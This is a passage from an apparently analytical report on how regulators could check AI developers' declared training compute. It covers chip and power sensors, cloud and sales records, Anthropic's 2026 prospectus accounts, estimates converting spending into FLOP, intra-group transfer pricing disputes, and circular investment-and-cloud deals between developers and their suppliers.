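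Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. On his recordings, one caught every hidden run in one group but misclassified all the permitted work of reading users' prompts as training. The other made few such mistakes but missed one of the hidden runs. These errors occurred even though the two studies used the same type of chip, so the 97% accuracy may not hold in a different setup, let alone in a data centre with thousands of chips. No one has yet shown that these sensors work on a frontier training run.

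Inspectors could also compare a developer's declared work with its network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data passing between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. The design is schematic, and it does not address how to find undeclared chips.

### Secrets, customers and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about these checks. Re-running a training job exposes the code, data and model that a competitor would most like to steal. Sensors can expose secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which researchers used signals from chips to recover the design and contents of AI models, and to reconstruct users' text.

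Baker and colleagues suggest doing the sensitive checks inside a computer that both sides have secured. It could take in a large amount of information but output only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Some modern chips have a feature called Confidential Computing that aims to provide similar protection. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. For now, collecting less information is probably safer. A building's power meter that takes two readings a second should reveal much less than a probe that takes ten million.

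Cloud records raise a privacy problem because they show which customers use large amounts of computing and when. An AI company may not want its cloud provider to tell a regulator about an unannounced model, and there is no reason to include ordinary customers. Avellar and Grunewald would limit audits to customers above a set number of accelerator-hours. The regulator would need hours and totals, not the contents of customers' files. This answer to the privacy problem is fairly convincing for cloud audits, since the provider already holds the same figures for billing.

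The third concern is security. A register of every large data centre could help an enemy choose targets, and hackers could exploit a badly designed monitoring device. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite the risk of making them easier to target. They propose that both sides vet any device before installing it. They are more cautious about features that could also shut chips down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them.

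These objections are strongest against sensors on individual chips and against re-running, and weaker against sales records, bills and inspections, which reveal little about how a model works.

### What is ready to use?

| Method | Who must cooperate | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Cloud provider | Billing records exist, but audits of compute totals are a proposal |
| Sales and export records | Chipmakers, server makers and resellers | Available now |
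| On-site inspection | Data centre owner | In use |
| Delay-based location checks | Chipmaker and chip owner | Basic version built; Nvidia developing its own |
| Re-running declared work | Developer | Research |
| Facility power meter that detects training | Data centre owner | Simulation |
| Current sensor on a chip | Data centre owner | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Recorder for network traffic | Data centre owner | Design |
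| Satellite images and permits | No one | In use by researchers |

Regulators already use some of the simpler methods to track exported chips. BIS can review export documents, although Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so. It also requires data centres in one of its export programmes to keep inventories and report twice a year. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported AI chips. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

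Checking where chips are is different from checking a compute count. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no technical way to check a compute count, and researchers, not regulators, ran the sensor experiments published since his survey. Cloud audits also face a legal obstacle. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly cover renting chips through the cloud, though BIS could attach conditions to chip exports.

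A regulator wouldn't need new technology to notice that Larkfield's count was wrong. If Larkfield rented its chips, Bastion's bills would show the missing hours. If it owned them, purchase records and an inspection would establish that it had 20,000, and the electricity company could show when the chips were in use. Running a 30-megawatt site at full power for the undeclared 1,000 hours would use 30 million kilowatt-hours, far more than if the chips were idle.

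Larkfield could still claim that it spent those hours serving customers, or on a failed run that the counting rules let it leave out. Bastion's bills and the electricity company's records could not show whether either claim was true. The auditor would have to go back to Larkfield for its job logs and saved models, but would now know which six weeks to ask about.

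## What do a developer's audited accounts show, and what do they leave out?

A developer's accounts also record what it pays for chips, electricity and cloud computing. Private companies in the United States usually don't publish their accounts, but Anthropic had to in 2026 to sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus, which describes a company to possible investors, with the SEC on 26 October. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*.

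### What Anthropic reported

The figures below are in billions of dollars. They come from the October prospectus, as reported in Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), and from a 2 November update that CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) describes in detail.

| | First half of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
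| Revenue | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | 8.95 | 18.8 |
| Operating loss | 0.69 | 1.26 |
| Loss from changes in the value of notes and similar instruments | 72.4 | 94.3 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 104.0 |

The operating loss is the cost of running the business minus revenue. The net loss is over a hundred times larger in the first half, mainly because of convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose Larkfield borrows $1 billion through a note exchangeable for 10 million shares worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $180, the note is worth $1.8 billion. Because Larkfield reports the note at its current value, it records an $800 million loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. Anthropic's net loss arose mainly in this way as its valuation rose.

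The newsletter thezvi advises readers to treat the notes as if the lenders had already exchanged them for shares, which is sensible for judging the business. But Anthropic's shares had no market price before the listing, so the largest number in its accounts depended on an estimate.

The compute expense matters more to a safety regulator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the first-half total into three parts. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, according to the accounts. The outlet estimates that free use of Claude, Anthropic's model, cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

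### What the auditor's opinion covers

SEC rules require a company going public to file audited accounts for full financial years, but allow more recent part-year accounts to be unaudited. The last full year before Anthropic's filing was 2025, when it had revenue of $4.6 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. The $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is therefore probably still unaudited. If so, about 88% of the revenue that Anthropic reported for 2025 and those nine months was unaudited when its shares began trading. The first audit of 2026 should come with the annual report in early 2027.

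An annual audit covers revenue, expenses, assets, debts and the notes that explain them. Some of these figures are easy to confirm with banks, such as the $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents that Anthropic reported at the end of September.

As with Larkfield's bank loan, a small error in Anthropic's revenue could be material, because some of its financing depends on that revenue. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion in notes to Broadcom, a chip supplier, to help pay for leased equipment. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic does not meet certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, that would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

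The auditor's opinion does not cover every number in a prospectus. Run-rate revenue, which investors follow closely, is not covered. It projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). If Larkfield earned $300 million in usage fees in 28 days and $50 million a month in subscriptions, its run-rate revenue would be $4.5 billion. If $40 million of those usage fees came from one customer's unusual project, that project would account for $520 million of the total. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

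Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating income that leaves out employees' pay in shares and some charitable donations. Its third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, while its adjusted operating income was $2.5 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About $2 billion of the difference came from a programme that matches employees' donations. SEC rules require a company to show how it gets from the standard figure to the adjusted one, so readers can check the calculation and decide whether to ignore those costs.

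Accounting rules don't require developers to report how many chips they have or their total FLOP. Anthropic names four families of chips it uses, but Tom's Hardware found no breakdown between them and no figure for their power capacity. Anthropic says training runs can last weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The same description would fit a Larkfield run well below the EU threshold or one above the American thresholds.

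Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says this probably includes other AI companies training models on Claude's answers. Those customers' payments are genuine revenue, so a financial auditor would have little reason to find out what they did with the answers, but a regulator counting the compute behind a model trained on those answers would want to know.

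### What did the SEC check?

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of the prospectus on 1 June 2026. In such reviews, SEC staff send questions about the draft, and the company answers or revises the text. National Law Review lists common requests, such as clarifying an accounting policy, giving more detail on contracts or supporting a business claim. Anthropic submitted five confidential amendments before it filed publicly. During that time it changed its table of future obligations to separate two types of lease, but outsiders can't tell from the drafts alone whether the staff asked for the change. The SEC normally publishes this correspondence some weeks after a review ends.

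This review is like the "desk audit" that an SEC employee described after Enron, except that a company cannot sell its shares until the review is over. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

According to National Law Review, Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments blank in its October filing, along with the whole table of obligations, and filled both in on 2 November. Investors then had 17 days to consider the total before trading began. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) instead describes the total as redacted.

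SEC rules also let a company redact terms in the contracts it attaches to a filing if the terms are not material and the company treats them as confidential. The SEC can ask for the full text. A company would want to redact details such as the number of chips and the price per hour, which are what a compute regulator would most want to see.

Investors will wait longer for a report on Anthropic's internal controls. Under the SEC's long-standing rules, a newly listed company can leave management's assessment of those controls out of its first annual report. Anthropic would therefore publish its first assessment in early 2028, covering 2027, more than a year after listing. A company of its size should also need an auditor's opinion on the controls then. The law exempts "emerging growth companies" from that opinion for up to five years, but Anthropic did not claim that status in its filing.

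### How much computing has Anthropic agreed to buy?

While the total was missing, journalists estimated it from the information they had. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) reports an estimate by *Fortune*, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up the contracts that Anthropic named. The two totals differed by more than $350 billion.

| Source | Total | What the total includes |
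|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi | About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years |
| Reuters, cited by IBTimes UK | At least $518 billion | A decade of spending, from an earlier confidential draft |
| *Fortune*, relayed by UA.News | $542–567 billion | $417 billion in agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| Kahawatungu | About $637 billion | Contracts with seven named suppliers |
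| Tom's Hardware | $782–807 billion | The same seven, plus chips from AMD and capacity without a fixed price |
| Anthropic, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases |
| Anthropic, 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases |

The two largest press estimates are consistent. $637 billion plus $20 billion for AMD and $125–150 billion for the capacity without a fixed price comes to $782–807 billion. Anthropic's own total leaves out $150–175 billion of possible payments with no fixed amount. On a comparable basis, its total is therefore roughly $250 billion above the contracts it named in October. Tom's Hardware noted that the October filing mentioned other deals without describing them, and Anthropic signed or enlarged some contracts later.

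Even the November filing had two totals for obligations, about $320 billion in the table and $895.4 billion in the text. The larger figure includes contracts signed after September, and the table probably also leaves out leases on equipment that Anthropic had not yet received.

The total also combines firm commitments with ones that Anthropic could cancel. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for capacity as they deliver it, whether or not Anthropic uses it. Its contract with SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, is worth up to $120.5 billion, but after early 2027 either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $9 billion over those 90 days.

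Only $70.7 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic expects about half the total to fall due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. An auditor can check these amounts against signed contracts. But the amounts are for computing that Anthropic may buy, so an auditor can learn little from them about the model it trained last spring.

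### Judgements that move the numbers

Honest accountants can record the same computing in different ways. If Larkfield buys 20,000 chips for $30,000 each, it spreads the $600 million cost over the years it expects to use them. The yearly expense is $100 million if it expects six years of use and $200 million if it expects three, even though the chips do the same work. A regulator who estimated Larkfield's compute from this expense could be wrong by a factor of two. The choice matters less for Anthropic, which rents most of its capacity, than for companies that own their chips, including some of Anthropic's suppliers.

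Accounting for rented computing requires other judgements. Larkfield's contract with Bastion costs $1.5 billion a year for four years. If Bastion sets aside particular chips that Larkfield controls, the contract probably contains a lease, and Larkfield would record a debt of about $5.0 billion when the lease starts, the present value of the four payments at 8% interest. If Bastion can use any of its chips to supply the computing, Larkfield is buying a service and records no such debt. This distinction helps explain how Anthropic could report $6.2 billion of debt alongside $900.9 billion of commitments.

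The type of lease also affects operating profit. Under an operating lease, Larkfield would record the full $1.5 billion a year as an operating expense. Under a finance lease, which accountants treat more like a purchase with borrowed money, it would record about $1.24 billion as an operating expense and list the interest separately. Operating profit would be about $260 million a year higher under the finance lease, even though the chips and payments are the same.

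Reported revenue depends on who counts as the seller. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Larkfield's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Larkfield reports either $100 of revenue and a $20 expense (gross) or $80 of revenue (net), depending mainly on which company controls the service before the customer gets it. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (June 2026) argued that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to competitors that report net.

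Anthropic includes its partners' share of revenue in its sales and marketing costs, which came to $3.17 billion in the first half. If all of it had gone to partners, reporting revenue net of their share would have cut it by 19%, to $13.1 billion. The actual effect must be smaller because some of the money paid for marketing. If the rules require Anthropic to report gross revenue, it is too harsh to say that the company inflates its revenue, but comparisons with competitors that report net should adjust for the difference.

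The accounting judgement closest to a compute count is how to divide the cost of shared chips. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". According to Tom's Hardware, it doesn't disclose how it splits the cost between serving customers and research. On the reported split, Anthropic keeps 85% of its revenue after paying to serve customers. If 10% of the other $5.93 billion in costs were counted as serving customers, that share would fall to 82%. Investors might then value the company differently, although its operating loss would be the same.

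To check the split, Anthropic's auditor would presumably need some record of what the chips were used for. A safety regulator needs the same evidence to separate training from other work. But the auditor only has to decide whether the split is reasonable for the accounts, and nobody has to send the records to a safety regulator.

### From dollars to FLOP

Could a regulator estimate Anthropic's compute from its spending? The calculation below is only an illustration, and neither Anthropic nor Tom's Hardware made it. It starts with the $5.93 billion that did not go on serving customers in the first half of 2026:

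FLOP = spending ÷ price per accelerator-hour × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

The prices Anthropic actually pays are not public. The table's lower price, $2 an hour, is the one DeepSeek assumed. The upper price, $4, is an assumption that allows for newer chips and for capacity rented at short notice, which Anthropic describes as significantly more expensive. The peak rate, 989 × 10^12 operations per second, is that of Nvidia's H100, and the utilisation figures cover the range that Erben and colleagues give for language models.

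| Price per accelerator-hour | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| $4 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest, and the difference between them would be enough computation for about 50 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold. The true range is wider, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip with different speeds and prices.

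Even with more precise prices, an auditor could not identify individual runs from the total. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 2.4% of the $5.93 billion, and a run at the EU threshold costs $14 million. The $5.93 billion could therefore pay for one very large run, dozens of runs just above the American threshold, or thousands of experiments that never produced a finished model.

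Some of the money went to uses other than training. Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily, and it wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Mint. Anthropic records the expense as capacity becomes available, so an idle chip can add as much to the expense as a busy one. The cost of a training run that lasts from May to August would be split between two sets of accounts.

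The accounts are more useful for spotting implausible claims. Even at $2 an hour per chip and 60% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $94 million. A developer that spent $20 million on computing in total probably didn't train a model with that much computation, unless someone gave it chips or sold it time very cheaply. A developer that spent $5 billion on research computing and told California that it had no model above the threshold would need to explain how it had used that computing.

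### Developers without accounts of their own

OpenAI has also filed a confidential draft prospectus. Tom's Hardware reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it would not list in 2026. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) reports, citing CNBC, that the listing is expected in 2027. Until OpenAI files publicly, SEC staff can read its draft accounts, but outsiders must rely on company announcements and leaks. Anthropic was in the same position before October. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* pieced together the company's finances from public sources and warned that none of the material was audited.

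Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI belong to larger listed companies, which publish audited accounts. But those accounts combine AI training with other businesses, such as search, advertising or rockets. A company must report separate results for the divisions its managers treat as separate when running it, and an AI laboratory need not be one of them. If a company spends $100 billion a year on equipment, a $140 million training run equals about 0.1% of that amount.

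SpaceX makes the problem harder because it both trains models and rents chips to other developers. If it moved 10,000 chips from its own training to a customer's, its equipment costs would stay the same, and only the rental income might show the change. SpaceX's prospectus has still been useful for checking another company, because it disclosed Anthropic's largest known computing contract months before Anthropic published its accounts.

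## Can regulators follow money and compute between a developer and its partners?

Even good accounts may not show whether a developer paid an affiliate or investor a fair price, or what it received in return. Tax authorities have examined these questions for decades when both companies belong to the same group, but regulators have much less experience with deals in which an investor also sells the developer computing power.

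### Prices inside a group

A US developer might sell $10 billion of AI services a year to foreign customers through an Irish subsidiary, which pays its parent a royalty for the right to use the model. At 60% of sales, the royalty would bring $6 billion into the United States. At 20%, it would bring in $2 billion, and the other $4 billion of profit would stay in Ireland. With tax rates of 21% in the United States and 15% in Ireland, the lower royalty would save the company $240 million a year. The United States would lose $840 million in tax, and Ireland would gain $600 million. Tax reliefs can narrow the gap between the two rates, since the United States taxes some income from abroad at well below 21%.

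Under the arm's-length rule, the royalty should match what an unrelated company would have paid. Developers sell access to their models, but they rarely let an unrelated company run its own copy of the newest weights (a trained model's parameters) and keep the income. The closest examples are agreements with cloud companies that own large stakes in the developer, so those prices may not be at arm's length either.

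Research services are easier to price, because independent laboratories do research for a fee. But a firm that runs routine tests to order is a poor comparison for a team that might invent the next leading model. For shared computing, a group could divide the cost by revenue or by users, and both methods sound reasonable. Suppose a $140 million training run produces a model that the whole group sells, and the Irish subsidiary has half the revenue but 70% of the users. The subsidiary would owe $70 million based on revenue and $98 million based on users.

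### Why tax authorities fell behind

For a long time, each country's tax officials saw mainly the accounts of a multinational's local subsidiary. Irish officials could read the Irish subsidiary's accounts without knowing how much profit the group reported in Bermuda.

The OECD and the G20 group of large economies began a joint project against profit shifting in 2013. Two years later, the OECD estimated that profit shifting cost governments 4% to 10% of their corporate tax revenue, or $100 billion to $240 billion a year. The project led to country-by-country reports, which multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million must file. For each country, a group lists its revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets. An official who saw a subsidiary with four employees and $3 billion in profit would have reason to investigate.

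These reports help officials decide whom to audit, but they contain totals for each country, not the price of each transaction. The figure for tangible assets might show roughly where a developer owns its chips, but the reports are confidential and governments agreed to use them mainly for tax. Some of the information is now public through ordinary accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Platforms Reveals First Foreign Corporate Tax Bills* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed its foreign tax payments by country for the first time in January 2026, under a US accounting rule adopted in 2023. The payments included $567 million to Ireland.

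A subsidiary's profit can depend almost entirely on what the group charges it. Google Ireland had revenue of €95.1 billion in 2025 and a pre-tax profit of €4.9 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026). Charges from other Google companies pushed its administrative costs to €72.9 billion. If those costs had been 1% lower, profit would have been €729 million higher, an increase of about 15%. The charges move profit out of a country with fairly low taxes, so their size alone is not evidence of tax avoidance. An auditor would need to know which companies received the money and what they did to earn it.

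### Microsoft: an audit that began in 2007

The largest known US dispute over such prices involves Microsoft. The IRS began auditing the company in 2007, according to Outlook Business. In September 2023, the IRS told Microsoft it owed another $28.9 billion for the tax years 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. The main issue is how Microsoft divided its profits between countries. Fortune (2023) reported that IRS lawyers on the case believed it was by far the largest US audit ever.

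Microsoft disputes the claim in *An update on our IRS tax audit* (2023). It says that it followed the rules and that tax it has already paid under a 2017 law could reduce the bill by up to $10 billion. That would still leave almost $19 billion.

In its accounts for March 2026, Microsoft (2026) said it would contest the claim through the IRS's appeals office and, if necessary, in court. It did not expect a final resolution within 12 months. The IRS was also still auditing tax years 2014 to 2017. Nineteen years after the audit began, the government still has only a proposed figure. Microsoft has recorded $29.3 billion of liabilities for all its uncertain tax positions, so investors can at least see that the amounts at stake are large.

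### Facebook: what is an intangible asset worth?

Facebook, now called Meta, made a similar arrangement in September 2010. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the US company and its Irish subsidiary agreed to share the cost of future technology in proportion to the benefit each expected. The subsidiary got the rights outside the United States and Canada. It also had to pay for what Facebook had already built, including its technology, user relationships and brand. The lower the value of those assets, the less income the US company would have to report.

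The IRS used the "income method", which involves estimating what the subsidiary will earn from the assets, subtracting what it could have earned from its best realistic alternative, and converting the difference into today's value. The result depends heavily on assumptions. An asset that earns $1 billion a year for ten years is worth $6.1 billion today at a discount rate of 10%, but $4.2 billion at 20%. An AI model's useful life could matter even more. If competitors made a model with the same annual earnings obsolete after three years, it would be worth $2.5 billion at the 10% rate.

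| Date | Who made the estimate | Value of Facebook's assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Facebook | $6.3 billion |
| July 2016 | IRS, in its first notice | $13.88 billion |
| At trial | IRS's expert | $19.945 billion |
| August 2025 | Facebook, applying the ruling | $7.79 billion |
| August 2025 | IRS, applying the ruling | $8.24 billion |

The 2016 figure comes from EY's *Tax Court rules for first time that income method is valid* (2025), and the last two come from Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025).

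In May 2025 the court upheld the method and the regulations behind it, but found that the IRS had abused its discretion by using the wrong inputs. Facebook lost most of the legal arguments, as Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* reports, but it did much better on the amount. Even the IRS's revised value was only 31% above Facebook's original one and 59% below what the IRS had argued for at trial.

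The original tax bill for 2010 was $1.73 million, but Facebook warned investors that it could owe up to $9 billion if the IRS's position applied to later years. The IRS took almost six years to issue its notice, and the court ruled almost 15 years after the deal. The case was the first in which the court applied regulations that took effect in January 2009. The IRS had lost earlier cases against Veritas and Amazon under the previous rules.

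Since the ruling, the IRS has claimed about $16 billion in tax and penalties from Meta for 2017 to 2019, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Fights $16 Billion Deficiency on Heels of Tax Court Ruling* (2025). This time it is relying on "periodic adjustments", which let it revise a price after seeing how much profit the assets produced. Bloomberg Tax's *New Meta Tax Fight Debuts IRS Transfer Pricing ‘Double Tap’* (2025) suggests that Meta could be the first company to test the IRS's newly assertive use of this power. Meta says the IRS wants a "do-over" on assets the court has already valued, according to Moses's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case* (2026). In September 2026 the IRS replied that Meta was repeating arguments that an appeals court had already rejected, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*.

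Periodic adjustments would suit AI models, because nobody can reliably predict a new model's profits and the developer knows more about the model than the IRS does. Meta's objection also has some merit, since a company can't know its tax bill if officials can revise an honest forecast years later. If the court rejects this use of periodic adjustments, the IRS will have to challenge a developer's forecasts using only what people could have known at the time.

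The IRS does sometimes win. It beat Coca-Cola in 2020, and the company paid $6 billion in tax and interest, though its appeal was still before a court in June 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *Coca-Cola Shakes Up $20 Billion Tax Dispute*. Long delays can also do less harm to tax collection than to safety regulation, because a late tax bill comes with interest. If a developer licensed a model to a subsidiary today and the dispute took as long as Facebook's, a court would rule in 2041, too late for any finding about the model's training to be useful to a safety regulator.

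### An AI laboratory paid by its own group

UK law requires DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, to publish accounts. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows revenue of £1,325 million, all of it paid by other companies in its group for research, and a profit of £174 million. In 2017 its revenue was only £54 million, according to DeepMind (2018). It made its first profit in 2020, and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* noted that DeepMind gave no specific reason for that year's jump in revenue.

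The group decides what it pays DeepMind, so DeepMind's profit is weak evidence of whether its research made money. DeepMind's revenue exceeded its administrative expenses by about 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. If the margin had stayed at 10%, its 2024 profit before tax would have been about £100 million lower, and UK tax at 25% about £25 million lower. There may be a good reason for the change. DeepMind says its costs fell because other group companies charged it less, and the group may not pay a margin on every type of cost. A tax inspector would want to see the contract that sets these payments to check whether this explains the higher margin.

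DeepMind's auditor, EY, concluded that the accounts give a true and fair view. That does not mean EY certified that each price within the group matched what unrelated companies would have agreed. The accounting framework DeepMind uses also lets a wholly owned subsidiary omit many details of its dealings with the rest of its group.

The accounts are even less useful for checking compute. DeepMind reports using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, enough to run about 560 AI chips for the year if each needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. At the speed of Larkfield's chips, they could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold and almost certainly less than Google's largest models took. The energy figure covers only operations that DeepMind controls, so it appears to describe offices rather than the Google data centres that train the models. EY did not audit that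 part of the report. Even the staff work for other Alphabet companies on paper, so a regulator would have to examine the whole group to find the people, chips and money behind one model.

OpenAI's UK subsidiary works in a similar way. Its parent reimburses its costs and adds a margin, an arrangement known as cost-plus. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) reports that the subsidiary had revenue of £293 million and a pre-tax profit of £31.7 million in 2025, which implies a margin of about 12% on costs. OpenAI as a whole made a large loss that year, but under cost-plus Britain still gets some tax. But if the London team discovered something worth $10 billion, the subsidiary would still earn only its margin, unless the tax authority could show that the arrangement undervalued the team's contribution.

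### When an investor is also the supplier

Transfer-pricing rules usually don't apply to deals between a developer and a minority investor, even though these deals can be larger than any the developer makes with its own subsidiaries.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, and Google has invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Daily Sabah (2026) gives the same $33 billion total for Amazon but splits it into $13 billion paid and $20 billion promised. Its total for Google is $40 billion instead of $43 billion, perhaps because it leaves out Google's earliest investments.

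Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google. Both companies also sell access to Claude. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. It held about 27% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The chipmaker Nvidia's connection to a developer is often less direct. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's money could therefore return to it through Microsoft, and a regulator who looked only for direct payments from Anthropic to Nvidia would miss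 that route.

The same money can appear several times in the accounts. If Bastion pays $1 billion for new shares in Larkfield, and Larkfield spends it on cloud computing that costs Bastion $600 million to provide, the two companies would record the following.

| | Bastion | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | $1 billion asset | $1 billion of new capital |
| Cloud services | $1 billion revenue | $1 billion expense |
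| Cost of providing them | $600 million expense | None |
| Effect on profit | $400 million gain | $1 billion loss |
| Effect on cash | $600 million less | No change |

These entries could all be accurate, but Bastion has in effect swapped computing that cost it $600 million for shares, and its reported profit has risen by $400 million. The profit is real only if the shares are worth what Bastion paid. If they were worth $800 million, the extra $200 million would look like a discount to a customer, and accounting rules would generally require Bastion to subtract it from revenue. Bastion's auditor would have to value shares in a private company to know whether Bastion had overpaid.

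US accounting rules require companies to disclose the nature and amount of material related-party deals. The SEC also requires a listed company to describe deals above $120,000 with its directors, senior executives and owners of more than 5% of any class of its voting shares. These tests may not automatically cover an investor with non-voting shares, which Amazon and Google reportedly held in Anthropic in early 2025. Such an investor can still be a related party if it has significant influence over the company. Even full disclosure gives only dollar amounts, not the price per accelerator-hour or the number of hours.

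### What the Federal Trade Commission obtained

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, can order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. The companies supplied information until September. In January 2025, FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

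The partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, an arrangement the FTC's staff called "circular spending". At least one cloud company had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate and that different teams had negotiated them. But internal documents suggested that more than one of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. An auditor with only the signed contracts might have accepted the public explanation.

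Staff also found that some developers got much larger discounts on computing than some advertised discounts, such as Google's public offer of about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment. The study did not collect the discounts that other large customers negotiated privately, so it could not establish whether these developers got special treatment. Hidden discounts also make it harder to estimate compute from spending.

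The cloud companies had detailed information about their partners. At least one could see its developer's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. A regulator could compare a developer's answers with the records its cloud partner used to plan data centres. As an investor, the cloud partner would not be neutral, but planning records made at the time would be harder to adjust later than a reply written for the regulator.

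The study fell well short of an audit. It described contract terms and internal documents, covered only three partnerships, and disclaimed any formal legal or economic analysis. The public version omits many details to protect business secrets. The FTC voted to release it, with Ferguson (2025) and one other commissioner dissenting in part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Still, a single agency obtained confidential documents from both sides of these deals within about eight months, without first having to prove wrongdoing. It could presumably have asked for accelerator-hour figures as well.

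### Supplier finance or inflated demand?

Suppliers in many industries help customers pay. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers sometimes finance airlines. A cloud company may be well placed to do the same because it knows how much computing the developer uses and can rent the chips to someone else if the developer fails. One company made this argument in an internal document the FTC obtained, reasoning that it could resell the equipment or use it internally.

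The less favourable comparison is the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent lent billions of dollars to new phone companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. The sales looked like evidence of demand until many of the customers went bankrupt. Similarly, if Larkfield failed, Bastion would lose a large customer and much of its investment at the same time.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic currently pays for its computing from revenue, not from its investors' money. In the first half of 2026, its revenue covered its computing bill and all its sales, marketing and partnership costs, with about $4 billion left for other expenses. An auditor should still check how much of that revenue came from the investors' own use of Claude rather than from outside customers buying through the investors' marketplaces.

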